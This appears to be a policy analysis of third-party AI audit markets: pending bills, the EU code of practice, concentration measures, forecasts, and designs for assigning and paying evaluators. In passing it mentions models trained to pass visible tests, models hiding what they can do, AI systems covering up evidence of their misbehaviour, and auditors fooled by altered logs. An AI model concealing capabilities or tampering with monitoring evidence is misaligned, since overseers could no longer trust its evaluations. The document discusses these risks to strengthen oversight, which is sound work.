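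Virginia may start by licensing IVOs. Its HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study how the state could do this. A bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which advised legislators in Illinois and testified in California, thinks Virginia could become a good place to start an IVO because so many technology companies there work for the federal government.

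A Massachusetts bill would require annual audits and an evaluation of risks about every four months. An annual audit alone could miss several new models, so more frequent evaluations make sense. But one audit and three evaluations a year would take much more of the evaluators' time than the single audit in Illinois, and could leave some developers waiting for an evaluator.

### Federal drafts

A draft federal bill would combine compulsory audits with licensing. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. CAISI, the government institute that already tests models, would license IVOs and set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest. Each large frontier developer would have to have a licensed IVO audit it twice a year and give the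 IVO unredacted records and access to staff.

CAISI would receive the results, publish combined findings and refer possible violations to the attorney general. It could suspend an IVO or cancel its licence. Because CAISI would see every IVO's reports, it could notice an IVO that rarely found problems, which California's agency could not easily do. But the developer would still choose its IVO from the licensed ones. If CAISI approved only three and two had conflicts of interest, a developer would have no choice, and CAISI might hesitate to suspend the remaining one.

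Congress has not passed this draft or either of two later proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that both later proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on a developer's permission or fees, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that METR and the developers want to hire.

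Anthropic has proposed its own version of compulsory evaluation, which the California committee quotes at length. Developers would have to start using a qualified evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator, which could have no financial interest in the developer, would review the developer's risk report and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic also suggests that the government explore licensing and help pay for evaluators, directly or through a common fund. Public money could bring in new evaluators, but six months is very little time to train them. Certifiers had several years under the European medical device reform, and a long queue still formed.

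### Europe's exception for missing evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, deals with the shortage directly. Developers can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and notified bodies have no role in it. Most large American developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must have them tested for severe risks by qualified outside evaluators. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. Developers must give them enough access, time and information, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, because a developer that can read the tests can train its next model to pass them. Developers choose the evaluators and include any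 reports from them in what they send to the EU's AI Office.

A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also skip the evaluation if it looked for evaluators early and could not find any. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

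This exception avoids the kind of queue that kept new medical devices off the European market. But a developer could create a shortage by offering evaluators poor access or strictly limiting what they can publish, then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms the developer offered and its reasons for rejecting each applicant. The office would also learn from the rejected applications whether the market really lacked evaluators or the developer just didn't like those who applied.

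### One examination or seven

Suppose the Illinois law, the Massachusetts bill and the June federal draft all applied, and none accepted an audit done for another. Each developer would need seven examinations a year: one for Illinois, four for Massachusetts and two for the federal government. Six developers would need 42. If a single examination could satisfy all three, three a year for each developer might be enough, or 18 in total.

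Rules that differ between states would also favour large national auditors. Suppose keeping up with each state's rules and paperwork costs an auditor $50,000 a year, or $250,000 for five states. A small evaluator with two clients would have to recover $125,000 from each, while a firm with a hundred clients would need only $2,500 from each. The small evaluator could therefore lose work to the larger firm even if it were better at finding faults.

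SB 813 requires California's agency to accept existing audits where they meet substantially similar requirements, and to align its criteria with established professional standards. If other states did the same, a small evaluator could qualify once and work in all of them. But a company could look for the state with the easiest requirements, much as device makers could get a certificate from any EU country and use it in all the others. States could reduce this risk by accepting one another's audits only if they also shared complaints and the results of repeat audits.

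## The structure AI assurance is likely to take

Conflicting state rules would favour large auditors, but regulation is only one factor in how many assurers a market can support. The older markets also differ in their buyers, their costs and the access an examiner needs.

| Market | Buyers | Fixed cost of competence | Secret access | Legal mandate | Who chooses and pays | How soon errors show | Structure |
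|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product testing and inspection | Very many | Low for one test, high for a global network | Little | Often | Usually the maker | Often only after an accident | Ten largest have about 25% of outsourced work |
| Ship classification | Thousands | High | Some | Yes, and insurers insist | Shipowner | Often years | Twelve societies class over 90% of the fleet |
| EU medical devices | Thousands | High | Design files | Yes | Maker | Often years | 52 bodies, eight with about two-thirds of certificates |
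| Audits of large companies | Hundreds per country | Very high | Full accounts | Yes | Company | Often years | Four firms |
| Credit rating | Thousands | Moderate | Little for company bonds, essential for mortgage securities | Indirect | Issuer | Years | Three agencies |
| Gujarat pollution audits | Hundreds | Low | Site visits | Yes | Factory, until the reform | Days, if someone rechecks | Dozens of small firms |
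| New York emissions tests | Millions | Very low | None | Yes | Driver | Almost never | 11,423 stations |
| SOC 2 reports | Thousands | Low to moderate | Security records | No, but customers insist | Company | After a breach | At least 261 firms |
| Everyday AI products | Thousands | Low for certificates, higher for agent tests | Some | Rarely | Company | Days to years | Many suppliers |
| Most advanced models | About a dozen | Very high | Essential | Mainly Illinois | Developer chooses, donors often pay | Unclear | Six organisations at two developers |

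### What went with concentration

In all eight older markets, the examined party usually chose and paid its examiner, at least until Gujarat's reform, so that arrangement can't explain why New York has thousands of emissions stations while three agencies dominate credit rating. Legal mandates don't explain it either, since the law requires examinations for both drivers and listed companies. Slow discovery of errors is also an unlikely explanation, because it is common to almost all of these markets.

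Markets were concentrated where the work was beyond a small firm, such as auditing a bank with subsidiaries in 40 countries, or where readers wanted a name they already knew. Credit rating was hard to enter because investors and regulations already relied on the established agencies, even though a few analysts can rate a company's bonds from its published accounts.

Many small firms survived in markets where a small firm could do the whole job and readers of the reports accepted any licensed supplier. Hundreds of firms do SOC 2 audits, even though the work gives them access to clients' security records, so the need for confidential access probably keeps newcomers out only when a leak would be very damaging.

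Eight cases can't establish causes, and several are famous because something went wrong. None involves as few buyers as the market for assessing advanced models. The nearest precedent is the rating of mortgage securities, where a few investment banks could shut out an agency. Three agencies dominated that market too, but they were still vulnerable to pressure from their customers.

### Everyday products: a few famous names and a long tail

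Testing and certification markets often have a few global brands, which grow by acquisition, and many smaller specialists. Most of this pattern should carry over to ordinary AI products, because thousands of companies need a certificate, a small firm can audit an AI management system, and accreditation lets a newcomer sell the same certificate as SGS. Some large customers will prefer a familiar name, which should let KPMG or BSI charge more without driving out their smaller rivals.

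There is less evidence for growth by acquisition. Security companies and OpenAI have bought testing start-ups, but few certifiers have changed hands. Even if the large testing companies start to buy AI certifiers, this might not raise their share of the AI market much, since hundreds of purchases have barely raised their share of the older market. Consolidation could also take longer than the four years left until 2030, as eight large accounting firms took 13 years, from 1989 to 2002, to become four.

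There seems to be about a 75% chance that the market will have this structure at the end of 2030, meaning that no assurer has more than 20% of the revenue and the ten largest together have less than 60%. Most of the remaining 25% is the chance that the market consolidates faster under the accounting firms. The forecast should change if one large company buys several accredited AI certifiers in a year, or if big customers start to accept certificates only from named firms, as some banks once did with auditors. Medical AI is an exception, because a few notified bodies already have most of the experience.

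A monopoly could also form in standard-setting. If every large company demanded AIUC-1, dozens of auditors might compete to apply it, but all of them would depend on AIUC. The auditors' HHI would be low, but it would not reflect AIUC's power.

Insurance could push the market in this direction. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat insurance, procurement and investors' due diligence as ways for markets to reward safer AI. They also point out that many products share the same underlying models, so one fault can cause losses across several industries. An insurer covering 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, expects ten claims. But if 400 of them use the same model and it fails, the insurer could face 400 claims at once. The insurer needs comparable information from every client to add up its exposure, which is a good reason to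 insist on the same certificate from all of them. There is perhaps a 25% chance that most large American companies will require the same private certificate for AI agents by 2030.

### Advanced models: few evaluators and even fewer buyers

The market for assessing the most advanced models will probably stay very small, because evaluators need access, rare skills and a lot of computing power. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships, all with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three were on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, and METR did them without any company's involvement.

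Open models therefore give new evaluators a way into the market. They can practise on these models and publish the results without anyone's permission. But this work doesn't show that they can keep a developer's secrets, and it doesn't reveal how OpenAI monitors models inside the company.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. It adds that fully repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing, and it leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. Developers have some interest in saying that few outsiders are qualified, so the report is better evidence of who makes these decisions than of how scarce qualified assessors are.

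Those decisions have given developers considerable control. METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers, but OpenAI is setting the standards for its own assessment, which a listed company can't do for its audit.

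Evaluators have some power. METR accepts no pay for its assessments, so a developer can't punish it by withholding fees, and dropping METR after a critical report would look bad. Compulsory audits would give evaluators more power. If a dozen developers each needed a qualified auditor every year, an evaluator could refuse poor terms and work for another developer.

There is about a 70% chance that five or fewer organisations will do at least 80% of the in-depth outside assessment of the most advanced models at the end of 2030. The chance that developers will still have the stronger bargaining position is lower, at about 60%, because that outcome depends more on new laws.

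### What the agreements add up to

The seven agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced, two of them with METR, give an HHI of about 1,837 for the evaluators. The same calculation for the buyers, with four agreements for OpenAI and three for Anthropic, gives

10,000 × (4² + 3²)/7² ≈ 5,102.

By this measure the buyers are far more concentrated than the sellers, which fits their control over the terms.

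Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. A merger of any two of the five smaller evaluators would raise the index by 10,000 × 2/7², or about 408 points.

The index's current level doesn't mean much. If Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face produced one more agreement, the index would fall to 1,563, in the moderately concentrated range, but the other evaluators would be as hard to replace as before.

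The count also gives equal weight to agreements of very different sizes. Six METR employees working at Anthropic for a year would provide 72 person-months of work. Six people from Apollo Research will provide 24 person-months over four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks.

Measuring by spending would make Accenture the leader instead, because its planned investment averages at least $200 million a year. If METR spent all of its recent $71 million in commitments in one year and the other four organisations spent $20 million each, Accenture would have 57% of the spending and the index would be about 3,800.

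The seven agreements also leave out other testers, such as the government institutes and Pattern Labs, which OpenAI named to the Future of Life Institute in 2025. Adding every organisation that has tested a model would make the market look more open, but few have had comparable access.

None of the six companies in the White House Accord appears to have named a new auditor by 6 December. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four evaluators as part of its Accord commitments, so it may not name anyone else. If Anthropic and OpenAI add nobody and the other four companies hire one auditor each, there will be 11 agreements.

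| What Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do | HHI by agreements |
|---|---|
| Each hires a different new auditor | 1,074 |
| All hire the same accounting firm | 2,066 |
| All hire METR | 3,388 |

METR could hardly take on all four at its present size. Six teams of six would need 36 staff, and METR lists only 25 technical staff outside its leadership.

The type of auditor the companies hire will be more informative than the new index. The companies must also announce a roadmap for their technical safety controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If the roadmap lists specific controls, it would suit an accounting firm, which could check them one by one, but a promise to look for unknown dangers would need an evaluator.

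### Who might lead in 2030

The number of leading organisations is easier to predict than their type. The probabilities below are rough judgements about who will do the largest share of outside assessment of the most advanced models at the end of 2030.

| Outcome | Probability | What should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists such as METR and Apollo still lead | 40% | A pooled fund for evaluators, or Google or Meta granting deep access |
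| Accounting and consulting firms take over | 25% | At least three of the other four Accord companies hire such firms |
| Government institutes become the main testers | 20% | Congress places government evaluators inside developers |
| AI tools let many small firms enter | 10% | Small newcomers repeatedly find serious faults that established evaluators missed |
| Developers absorb most of the evaluators | 5% | A developer buys one evaluator and hires the senior staff of another |

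Specialists are the most likely to lead the market, mainly because they already have skilled staff and access to developers. They could lose both quickly. A serious leak of one developer's secrets would make the others afraid to grant access, and METR could struggle to keep its staff if its donors decided that companies or governments should pay for this work.

Accounting and consulting firms could overtake them by buying expertise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to lead the work. Faculty will test models, attack their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty only in January 2026, so a large firm can acquire such a team much faster than it could train one.

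The Big Four account for about 15 of the 25 percentage points. EY is already advertising to likely customers. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link et al., 2026) advises company boards on overseeing AI, and *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria et al., 2026) promotes independent assurance. This advertising is weak evidence, since firms often advertise services before they have many customers.

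The Big Four are more likely to share the work with specialists than to replace them. An accounting firm could sign the opinion that a developer kept its promises, while METR or Apollo tested the models. There is about an even chance that the Big Four will sign most of the audits that laws like Illinois's require, even if specialists do most of the testing. If three of the other four Accord companies hire accounting or consulting firms in December, the 25% estimate should rise to perhaps 35%, or by less if those firms only review documents.

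Government institutes have shown that they can do the technical work. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the American and British institutes were then called, jointly assessed an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and the strength of its safeguards, each running its own tests. Governments also have an advantage where the dangerous knowledge is classified, because developers may lack the information to write a good test.

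The prospects of government evaluators depend mostly on legislation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the United States will give them a compulsory role by 2030. If it does, they might have a 50% chance of becoming the main testers, because Congress could still underfund them or let private auditors do most of the testing. Without such a law, the chance might be 7%. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07, or about 20%. It would be higher under more optimistic assumptions about Congress.

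Developers will probably buy some evaluators, but not all of them. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman spoke several times with Goodfire while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. A developer in that position may want to employ the experts itself, especially when a rival has a stake in their company, as Anthropic does in Goodfire.

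There is about a 30% chance that a developer will buy at least one of the six organisations by 2030. But METR and Transluce are non-profits, so a developer would have to hire their staff instead of buying shares. Laws that require an outside auditor would create demand for a replacement each time a developer absorbed one.

Cheap AI tools could weaken the case for a small group, though they would help more with some tasks than others. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's results and testing its claims with different methods. An AI agent could repeat a documented test thousands of times with little human help. Inventing a test for a danger that nobody has described is harder to automate, although AI may well become good at that too before 2030.

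Lower labour costs would leave other barriers in place. Suppose an inquiry costs $10 million, with $6 million for staff and $4 million for computing. If AI cut the staff cost by 90%, the inquiry would still cost $4.6 million. The evaluator would also still need the developer's permission and records it could trust, since an automated auditor that read altered logs would produce the wrong answer. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools for observing these systems as critical to security.

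These barriers are much lower for ordinary products. Tarn could let ten small firms test its clinic-letter software through the same connection customers use, with little risk to its secrets. If AI cut the price of a thorough test from $50,000 to $5,000, many more firms could afford to offer one. Tarn could also afford to buy ten tests and show the hospital only the most favorable result.

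## The structure that would be safest

One good result is enough to make the sale, so Tarn can run ten tests and show the hospital only the best one. If the hospital insisted on seeing all ten, extra testing would make a dangerous product harder to sell. For the most advanced models too, the rule for combining auditors' verdicts matters more than the number of auditors.

### One approval or two

Suppose each of two auditors wrongly passes a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model passes 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²) if one approval is enough and 9% (0.3²) if the developer needs both. With five such auditors, the figures are 83% if one approval is enough and 0.2% if all five must approve.

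Stricter rules also hold back more safe models. The table assumes that each auditor wrongly objects to 10% of them.

| Approval needed from | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 30% | 10% |
| Either of two | 51% | 1% |
| Both of two | 9% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 22% | 3% |
| Both of two, with the same flawed test | 30% | 10% |

Two auditors who use the same flawed test make the same mistakes, so paying for the second adds no protection. If each auditor wrongly approves 30% of dangerous models and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, both approve a dangerous model with probability 0.09 + 0.21ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, that probability is 19.5%, compared with 9% if their mistakes were independent, and half the benefit of the second auditor is lost.

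When two auditors disagree, a single objection could trigger an examination by a public body instead of blocking the model. This would happen with 18% of safe models. If the public body made as many mistakes as the auditors, dangerous models would pass 9% + 42% × 0.3 = 22% of the time, the same as under majority rule among three auditors, but with less work. Dangerous models would pass 13% of the time if deeper access cut the public body's error rate to 10%.

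### Five designs

A developer can rely on approval from one friendly assessor only if it controls who examines it. The five main designs differ in how much of that control they leave the developer.

| Design | Rigor | Capture | Innovation | Capacity | If one assurer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open market: developers choose and pay | Uneven | High risk | Good | Grows only if developers want audits | Others can take over if they have access |
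| A few accredited firms under an oversight board | More even, if the board inspects real work | Clients still pay | Slower | Large firms can hire quickly | Severe, with few replacements |
| A single public inspector | High if it has enough experts | Political pressure replaces client pressure | Depends on one organisation | Public budgets and salaries limit it | Severe, with no second opinion |
| Licensed private verifiers, chosen by developers | Depends on how well government checks results | High risk if those checks are weak | Good in theory | Needs many clients | Moderate |
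| A levy-funded pool, assigned by someone else | Best direct evidence, from Gujarat | Low risk from clients, some from the assigner | Good if the pool keeps varied methods | Small at first | Limited, if the pool is large enough |

Anthropic and OpenAI currently use something close to the open market, although donors pay for much of the work. Evaluators in this position have reason to be tactful. In its pilot with four developers, METR tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. Such comparisons would be very useful to an insurer or a regulator, but a developer that came out badly could refuse to take part next time.

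### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit body like the PCAOB, which inspects companies' auditors. It would set standards for AI auditors, examine their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve the standards, but the body could pay its staff more than government salaries.

To guard against capture, they want many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and funding from several sources. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. This would prevent any single government from replacing most of the board, as the SEC recently did with the PCAOB, but seats could stay empty if the governments disagreed.

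Such a board does not require a small group of firms, which would be as hard to suspend as the Big Four.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Length | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system from outside, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
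| AAL-2 | Deeper access to systems, internal records and staff | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Every model, process and decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | All of this and the hardware, with several teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of advanced models and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

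At AAL-3, somebody other than the developer must pay the auditor. An open market in which developers pay therefore can't get past AAL-2, however honest the auditors are. At AAL-4, several teams must verify the developer's claims with "no shared dependencies". Two evaluators who rely on the same altered logs would fail that requirement, even if they worked for rival organisations.

The levels are a sensible way to stop a three-week test from passing as a full audit. But nobody has yet shown that audits at higher levels catch more faults, and the costs are rough estimates. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or UL Solutions, which could gain work from compulsory audits.

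### When a government should do the testing

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, nearly all American. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials check only the auditors.

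Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. The government could appoint experts from a pool to help. Private auditors under public supervision could review company procedures, carry out most security audits and run tests that need only a customer's access.

This division is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing in each industry, not how well it works. Governments inspect nuclear plants themselves, but this does not prove that private inspectors would do worse.

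Staffing is the main practical problem. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff of other regulators to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. An AI regulator would need 100 to 200 people for audits if staffed like the one for medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 if staffed like the one for nuclear cybersecurity. Revenue is a crude guide, since a model that earns ten times as much doesn't take ten times as long to test. With only about a dozen developers to examine, a few hundred people may well be enough. Britain's institute already has more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, but the American one has far fewer resources.

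Even a public inspector, if it were the only one, might keep using a flawed test for years because no other organisation would have the access needed to discover the flaw.

### Verifiers that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough, and that industry standards leave value judgements to people voters can't remove. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

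*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) already included the proposal's answer to companies shopping for a lenient regulator. Every licensed regulator must meet the government's target, so regulators should compete on cost and convenience but not on leniency. This works only if the government can tell whether a regulator has met the target. The government can count accidents involving driverless cars, but it can't count the biological attacks that a model might have made possible.

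In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, an expert group would license a testing company if its work gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. The experts would have to judge the company's methods, because they couldn't wait for an attack to see whether the tests worked. If they judged badly, the company that charged the least might be the one that skipped the most work.

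Hadfield and Clark themselves raise the more basic objection that two or three developers can't support a competitive market of regulators. Six developers might not be enough either. If each hired one regulator, and every regulator needed at least three clients to stay in business after losing one, the market would support only two regulators. The proposal would save the government a lot of work if it could supervise ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but supervising three regulators is not much easier than supervising six developers.

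They also acknowledge that governments may neglect the supervision, citing credit rating before 2008 and the Federal Aviation Administration's poorly funded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Aviation is one of the industries in which Stein and colleagues found the most public involvement, so public involvement doesn't guarantee good supervision by itself.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this proposal. It predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more work, and proposes that private bodies compete so that society can discover new ways of governing with AI. The agents could ease the staff shortage, but a cheaper verifier that depends on its client can still be lenient.

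California's SB 813 also relies on private verifiers, but it does not set a level of risk that they must achieve.

### Paying for vigilance

How a government pays verifiers can determine whether they do careful work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which each verifier decides whether to spend money on good detection. Developers see this decision and then choose whether to be safe.

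Suppose careful work costs a verifier $1 million more than careless work, which detects nothing. The government offers a bounty of $1.2 million for each unsafe developer that a verifier catches. Developers behave well when they see a careful verifier, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty, and ends up $1 million worse off than a careless one. Verifiers therefore stop doing careful work, and developers go back to taking risks.

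Bova and colleagues prefer "vigilant" pay, in which a verifier receives the $1.2 million unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. A careful verifier whose clients behave well now earns $0.2 million after costs, while a careless one earns nothing because it loses the payment when developers take advantage of it. In this example, careful work is profitable as long as the payment is more than $1 million.

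In the simulations, vigilant pay keeps many verifiers careful, but not all. If developers were safe regardless of who checked them, a careless verifier would earn $1.2 million and a careful one only $0.2 million. Verifiers then become complacent, and some developers become reckless again.

The larger difficulty is discovering what a verifier missed. Gujarat's rechecks did this for pollution readings, but an AI model's hidden ability might go undiscovered for years. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a government that can monitor developers independently, and that nobody knows what detection rate real verifiers would achieve. They also warn that a reputation system can act as a bounty if it rewards verifiers for reporting unsafe companies. A public table ranking evaluators by the number of faults they find could have this effect.

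In the model, a direct government regulator prevents more dangerous behaviour than private verifiers do, but it slows developers when the risk is too low to justify the delay. This result depends on the assumption that the government always makes the maximum effort. Bova and colleagues find that this over-regulation matters much less when AI could do great harm to people outside the company. Their model is therefore a weak argument against strict public testing of the most dangerous systems.

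### What a levy can and cannot buy

METR has estimated that a rigorous inquiry into one developer would need at least $10 million of computing. Two inquiries a year at each of six developers would cost

6 × 2 × $10 million = $120 million,

before salaries. That is about 0.5% of the $25 billion that Stein and colleagues give for the American industry in 2024, and AI companies earn much more now. If the six shared the cost equally, each would pay $20 million, or 4% of revenue for a developer that earned $500 million a year. A levy of 0.5% of revenue would cost that developer only $2.5 million.

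Brundage and colleagues expect even AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits to cost only several million dollars a year for each developer. If they are right, $120 million would pay for much more than two inquiries per developer.

Unlike donations, the levy would also end evaluators' reliance on AI developers for free computing. METR still uses free tokens from AI companies to run the companies' models, and a developer could stop providing them after a critical report. A fund financed by the levy could buy computing from any seller.

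Twelve two-month inquiries a year would occupy two teams of six, or 12 people. Adding a second team with a different method to every inquiry would raise that to 24, which still looks manageable. But keeping two such teams inside each of the six developers all year would take 72 people, almost three times METR's technical staff, and evaluators can't easily replace one another.

Funding can't quickly produce more skilled evaluators. If a new fund hires them away from METR or the government institutes, salaries rise but the number of evaluators stays the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers extra training, which could help because many already have the technical skills. A new evaluation organization also needs time to secure its systems and show that it can keep secrets. More funding won't immediately solve the problem of how to tell whether a model is hiding what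 it can do.

### The best-supported combination

For the most advanced models, the best-supported structure is a pool of evaluators funded by a levy. An independent board would assign and pay them, and a public institute would examine disputes and recheck some of the evaluators' work.

Each developer would have two evaluators from different organisations that use different methods. If either had a serious objection that the developer could not resolve, the institute would have to examine it before the developer could release the model or use it more widely inside the company. The institute would also run the tests that need classified information.

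The board would list the evaluators competent to do each job and choose one at random. A developer could reject an evaluator because of a conflict of interest or poor security but could not choose the replacement. Fees would not depend on the findings. The board could withhold payment for missed faults only where the evaluator was checking a simple factual promise, such as who can handle a model's weights. On harder questions, withholding payment would be unfair because the evaluator may have missed something that nobody yet knew how to find.

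Nobody has tried this whole structure on AI, and some parts of it have better evidence than others. The Gujarat experiment directly supports assignment, central payment and rechecks as a package. The case for using different methods is that a second evaluator adds less when it misses the same faults as the first, but nobody has measured how often METR and Apollo would miss the same fault. The evidence for a public institute is weaker still, since it rests mostly on what governments do in other dangerous industries.

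The board could start by assigning only the second evaluator. Anthropic would keep METR, and the board would send another organisation to read the evidence Anthropic redacted and check METR's interpretation. This would need fewer new people than replacing every existing agreement, and it would show whether assigned evaluators can work as well as invited ones.

### The case for letting developers choose

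The most serious objection to this plan is that evaluators need developers' help. A pollution auditor in Gujarat could measure the smoke from a chimney even if the factory's owner objected, but an AI evaluator has to find the right records among millions and persuade engineers to speak frankly about mistakes. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access partly because it trusted METR. A developer that had to accept an evaluator it didn't know might send every question to its lawyers and provide only what the law required.

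A central board would also create a new point of failure. If it favoured one method, every evaluator that wanted work would learn that method, and a second approval would soon add little to the first. A government that disliked strict evaluators could change the board's members instead of pressuring each evaluator. In an open market, by contrast, an unusual evaluator needs to convince only one developer or donor to support it.

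These are good reasons to phase the plan in, to fund some evaluators outside the board's control, and to let assigned evaluators publish when a developer obstructs them, but they are weaker reasons to let developers choose their evaluators permanently. An evaluator that relies on a developer's trust has access only as long as the developer wants it there, and the developer has most reason to withdraw access when the findings are bad. The case for assignment would be much weaker, though, if assigned evaluators repeatedly learned much less than invited ones at the same company.

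### Ordinary products need less

The safest structure is different for ordinary AI products. If 5,000 of them each needed an assigned examination every year at $50,000, the total would be $250 million a year, and a public board would have to schedule all the examinations for software that mostly can't cause a catastrophe. Rechecking a random 5% of the certificates would cost $12.5 million a year, an average of $2,500 across all 5,000 products, and would still give every certifier a reason to be careful.

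For most of these products, an open market with accreditation, random rechecks and a public record of failed or abandoned audits is probably enough. The public record would expose companies that shop around for a lenient auditor.

Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators also suit this market better than the market for advanced models. There are enough clients to support several regulators, and a government can often measure the results, for example by counting the invented symptoms in a sample of clinic letters. In Hadfield and Clark's example of an international market, seven regulators check face recognition software in three ways, and each country licenses only those whose methods it trusts. A company could then use one regulator in several countries. This would avoid the problem Europe had with medical devices, where countries had to accept each other's certifiers, even lenient ones.

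Insurers could also give AI companies a reason to reduce risk. Tomei and colleagues describe how rising premiums led owners of commercial buildings to install new roofs and make other improvements. Premiums for AI products could similarly lead companies to prevent losses, but only those that the company or its insurer would have to pay for. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

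Some ordinary products need stricter treatment because the people they harm did not choose them and may never find out what went wrong. A rejected job applicant can't make an employer switch to better software, and a patient rarely knows which program drafted a letter. A regulator should assign the examiner for these products, even if the underlying model poses no wider danger.
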